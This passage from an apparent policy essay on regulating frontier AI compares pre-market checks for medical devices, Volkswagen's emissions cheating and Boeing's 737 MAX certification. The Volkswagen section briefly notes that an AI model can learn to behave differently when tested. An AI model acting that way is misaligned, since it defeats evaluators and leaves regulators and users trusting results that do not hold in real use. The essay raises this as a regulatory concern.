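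Sharing the work would reduce the cost. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and concludes that such companies would benefit from a ready-made safety case for the underlying model, to which they could add an argument about their own product. Frontier developers do not currently supply these safety cases. A firm that spends $50,000 adapting the 70-billion-parameter model could hardly write a full case, but it might manage a few pages explaining why its changes do not undermine the original one. AI could draft those pages cheaply, though Barrett and colleagues caution that AI-generated documents can look coherent even when nobody involved understands the system.

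Below the frontier, the most practical use of a safety case may be to request an exception to the fixed tests. A developer whose agent exceeds the hacking limit could submit one to argue that its safeguards are sufficient. If 20 of the 300 developers did so each year, and each case took four person-months to review, the regulator would need about seven reviewers.

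## What pre-market checks in other industries have achieved

The records of pre-market checks in other industries are more useful to the debate over AI than accounts of how those checks are supposed to work, which both sides tend to argue from. Supporters of a check before release point out that cars, drugs and aircraft all need one, and opponents reply that an AI model is nothing like a drug. The records are especially useful where a regulator relied on existing products as a benchmark, on a fixed test, or on the manufacturer's own staff.

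### Medical devices

Since 1976, US law has sorted medical devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, go on sale without review. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which normally requires a clinical trial. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, usually take a route called 510(k).

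A company using the 510(k) route names a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that its own is "substantially equivalent". The new device qualifies if it has the same intended use and technology as the predicate. If only the technology differs, the company must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety. Laboratory tests are often sufficient. In 2012 the FDA charged $4,049 to review a 510(k) application and $220,500 for a premarket approval, according to *Medical Devices*, testimony by the head of its device centre (Shuren, 2011).

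Congress originally intended Class II devices to meet performance standards written by the FDA, in addition to being compared with older products. But the FDA never wrote standards for the vast majority of these devices, as the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) explains, so equivalence to an older product became the main requirement. The same could easily happen with AI. If a law put the 70-billion-parameter model in a middle tier before anyone had set numerical limits for that tier, its developer might have to show only that the model was no worse than one people could already download.

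The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, whether the 510(k) route protected patients and encouraged innovation. The institute concluded that, with some exceptions, the route was not designed to assess safety and effectiveness, and could not do so while equivalence was the standard. A new device is only as safe as its predicate, and nobody had individually evaluated most of the devices on sale in 1976, which many later ones were based on. The institute recommended replacing the route. It also said it did not believe there was a public health crisis, and that the data on devices in use were too poor to show how safe they were.

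Long chains of comparisons make this worse. Each device may differ only slightly from its predicate, but after many clearances the latest can be quite unlike the first, a problem known as predicate creep. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* lists metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical meshes among the well-known failures that others have traced to it. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* found 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. The FDA's public summaries contained no clinical data for any of the 11, and most had no summary at all.

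### What the recall figures show

*How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* examined the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 and found that 80 of 113 (71%) involved devices that had come through the 510(k) route. Critics of 510(k) often cite this study, but the figure means little without knowing how many devices took each route. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) counted every device that took either route from 2008 to 2017 and followed them all to the end of 2019.

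| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Recalled for the most serious reasons | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |

Devices cleared through 510(k) accounted for 97% of recalls, but they were also 99% of the devices. After allowing for time on the market, Dubin and colleagues found that an approved device was 2.7 times as likely as a cleared one to be recalled at any given time, and 7.3 times as likely to face the most serious type of recall.

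Approved devices are riskier to begin with, and the FDA and their makers watch them more closely after release, so their faults are more likely to come to light. The figures therefore don't show that the lighter check works better. The most serious recalls are much rarer in the lower tier, which suggests that the classes sort devices by risk reasonably well. About nine in ten cleared devices had no recall during the study, which is a decent record for such a cheap check, though some faults may go unreported.

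Comparing devices within the 510(k) route better tests whether relying on an existing product, called a predicate, is safe. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) found that devices whose predicates had had a recall of the most serious kind were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves as matched devices whose predicates had not. The rules allow companies to use such predicates. Of 127 devices with these recalls and known predicates, 56 had relied on at least one predicate that had also had one. The problem seems to be faulty predicates more than old ones, because in a separate study that MedTech Dive describes, devices that cited older predicates were less likely to be recalled.

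The FDA rejected the call to replace the 510(k) route. In 2011 Shuren said it "should not be eliminated" and that the agency was already making many of the improvements the institute wanted, according to California Healthline's *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process*. He and FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb later announced an optional alternative for well-understood devices, in which a company compares its product with published performance criteria instead of a predicate (*Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D. and Jeff Shuren, M.D*). This partly restores what Congress had planned in 1976. The FDA also considered retiring old predicates but dropped the idea after public comments. In 2023 it published draft advice against choosing predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls, according to MedTech Dive.

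Shuren's 2011 testimony includes some evidence that the stricter route for Class III devices prevents harm. European cardiologists had identified several heart devices that patients in Europe received before trials required in the United States showed them to be unsafe or ineffective. At the time, more than 70 private bodies approved devices in Europe, and critics accused companies of shopping around for an evaluator. Shuren was defending his own agency, though, so he had a reason to stress Europe's failures.

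### AI devices and the limits of comparison

The FDA has cleared many AI products through 510(k), most of them for narrow tasks such as reading scans. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) had been recalled. Many of the devices were new, so the overall rate may rise. More worryingly, 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. A better pre-market check might have caught faults that appeared so soon.

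Clinical testing may reduce recalls of AI medical devices, but the evidence is weaker than the raw recall rates suggest. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 7.8% of AI devices without a clinical study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that a typical device has a 4.9% chance of being recalled within a year without a study and a 3.7% chance with one, and the margins of error overlap almost completely.

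A 510(k) review works best when a product does a fixed job, changes little and resembles something that doctors have used for years. A program that finds fractures in X-rays meets the first condition and perhaps the second. The 70-billion-parameter model meets none of them. It has no single intended use to compare, its developer can retrain it in a week, and its nearest predicate might be six months old. The review is also slow enough that a new model may already have a successor by the time it ends. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA's target for the average 510(k) decision was 128 days in 2023, falling to 112 in 2027.

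The FDA doubts that its usual methods suit generative AI. In an August 2026 discussion paper that sets no policy, it said the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test a representative sample. It is considering an approach loosely based on how doctors qualify, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The FDA would test the finished medical product instead of the general-purpose model inside it. That would protect patients if a hospital used the 70-billion-parameter model to summarise their notes, but nobody would have tested whether the same model could help with a cyberattack.

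### Cars and the Volkswagen software

US carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards, and no official approves a model before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys cars from dealers, tests some of them and can order recalls. In the European Union, a national authority must approve each type of car before it goes on sale, based on tests that an authorised technical service carries out or witnesses. One member state's approval is valid across the EU.

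Declarations can work well when the standard is good. The US agency estimated in 2015 that safety technologies, many of them required by its standards, had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half. Americans are more than twice as likely as Europeans to die on the road, but they also drive more, often in larger vehicles, so the difference is weak evidence about which kind of check is better.

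Emissions are an exception to American self-certification. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify each model before sale, although it relies heavily on the manufacturer's tests and repeats only some of them. Volkswagen's diesel cars had official certificates in both the United States and Europe. Regulators tested some of the cars in the laboratory, and those cars passed.

Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests because their software could detect when they were being tested. In an emissions laboratory, a car runs on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds. The software monitored the steering wheel, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and turned the pollution controls fully on when these matched the test. On the road it turned the controls down, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs.

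Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by testing the exhaust of three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had hired them, and they published the results in 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit when tested on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too.

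Regulators took more than a year to establish the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and found they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception only in September 2015, after officials threatened not to certify its 2016 diesels. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including about 482,000 in the United States with the engine first under investigation.

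At the time, the EPA could fine Volkswagen up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for those 482,000 cars. The size of the potential fine did not deter the company, presumably because the people responsible thought they would not get caught. In Europe, the European Commission's research centre reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted much more on the road than in the laboratory, but national authorities did not look for illegal software.

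The EU has since changed both the test and the supervision. New types of car have had to pass an emissions test on the road since September 2017. The road limit was initially 2.1 times the laboratory limit. Since September 2020 the Commission has been able to test cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

Spot checks on the coding agent's real work would be equivalent to the on-road test, but the results would be harder to interpret. Nitrogen oxides had an agreed measurement method and a legal limit, so a small university team could show that Volkswagen's cars far exceeded it. There is no comparable unit for how much a model helps a hacker. Volkswagen's engineers also deliberately wrote software that behaved differently in tests, so investigators could find the code and question the people involved. A model can learn to do this without anyone intending it.

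### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses aviation as his model for regulating frontier AI. In his version of Anthropic's proposal, the independent evaluator could be a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

The FAA has one of the best records of any safety regulator. From February 2009 to January 2025, no crash of a US airliner killed more than one passenger. Pilots, airlines, air traffic controllers and accident investigators also contributed to this record, so nobody can say how much of it is due to the FAA's check on new aircraft designs.

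The FAA delegates most of that check to units inside aircraft manufacturers, which test designs and approve documents on its behalf. The members of these units are the manufacturer's own employees. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, its unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff. The FAA delegates this work because manufacturers have far more engineers who understand the product than the government could afford to hire, and the same is true of AI companies.

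Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software known as MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, even though the aircraft had two. A US House committee and the Transportation Department's inspector general investigated how the FAA had come to certify the design, and found several failures:

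- During development, Boeing increased the amount by which MCAS could move the tail in a single activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Important FAA officials did not know about the change.
- Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a fault within about four seconds. One of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, with a result he considered catastrophic. Boeing employees who were authorised to act for the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency.
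- In a 2016 survey of those employees, 39% of the people who replied said they had experienced undue pressure.

The FAA also made a serious mistake after the first crash, which shows that information from real use is of little value if the regulator does not act on it. The agency's analysts estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

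The FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and activate only once per event. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but tried to make it more independent, passing a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, has the FAA approve the people who join the company units, and penalises managers who interfere with their work. In 2024 an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing's reorganised unit was less exposed to interference, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs.

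A developer's staff could check the 70-billion-parameter model in the same way, and might well do it more competently than a government office. But the regulator would need to see the raw evidence, hear about late design changes, and be able to speak to the staff without their managers present. Amodei's private evaluators would at least not be checking their own employer's product.

Other parts of the aviation model are harder to copy. Aircraft designs change slowly, and engineers have studied decades of crashes to learn how wings, engines and sensors fail. Investigators can usually establish what caused an accident, and everyone agrees that a crash is a failure. Nobody has a comparable record for AI agents. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded all 387 MAX aircraft in service within days, which would be impossible with the copies of an open-weight model.

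Aviation also has a lower tier, which is a closer comparison for below-threshold models. Since 2004, makers of small "light-sport" aircraft have been able to declare that their designs meet industry consensus standards, instead of getting the full FAA design approval that an airliner needs. Most of these aeroplanes had a weight limit of 600 kilograms. In 2025 the FAA decided to replace it with other limits, including one on the speed at which the aircraft stalls, because a slow landing is usually easier to survive. The agency cited the good safety record of light-sport aircraft as a reason to let larger ones use the same route.

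That is encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on existing standards and a declaration for smaller AI models. The FAA also moved from a crude measure of size to one more closely related to danger, as many people would like AI regulators to do. But the FAA had two decades of accident records to guide it. A small aircraft can also usually kill only the few people on board and perhaps some on the ground, whereas the 70-billion-parameter model's training compute puts no comparable limit on the harm the model could do.
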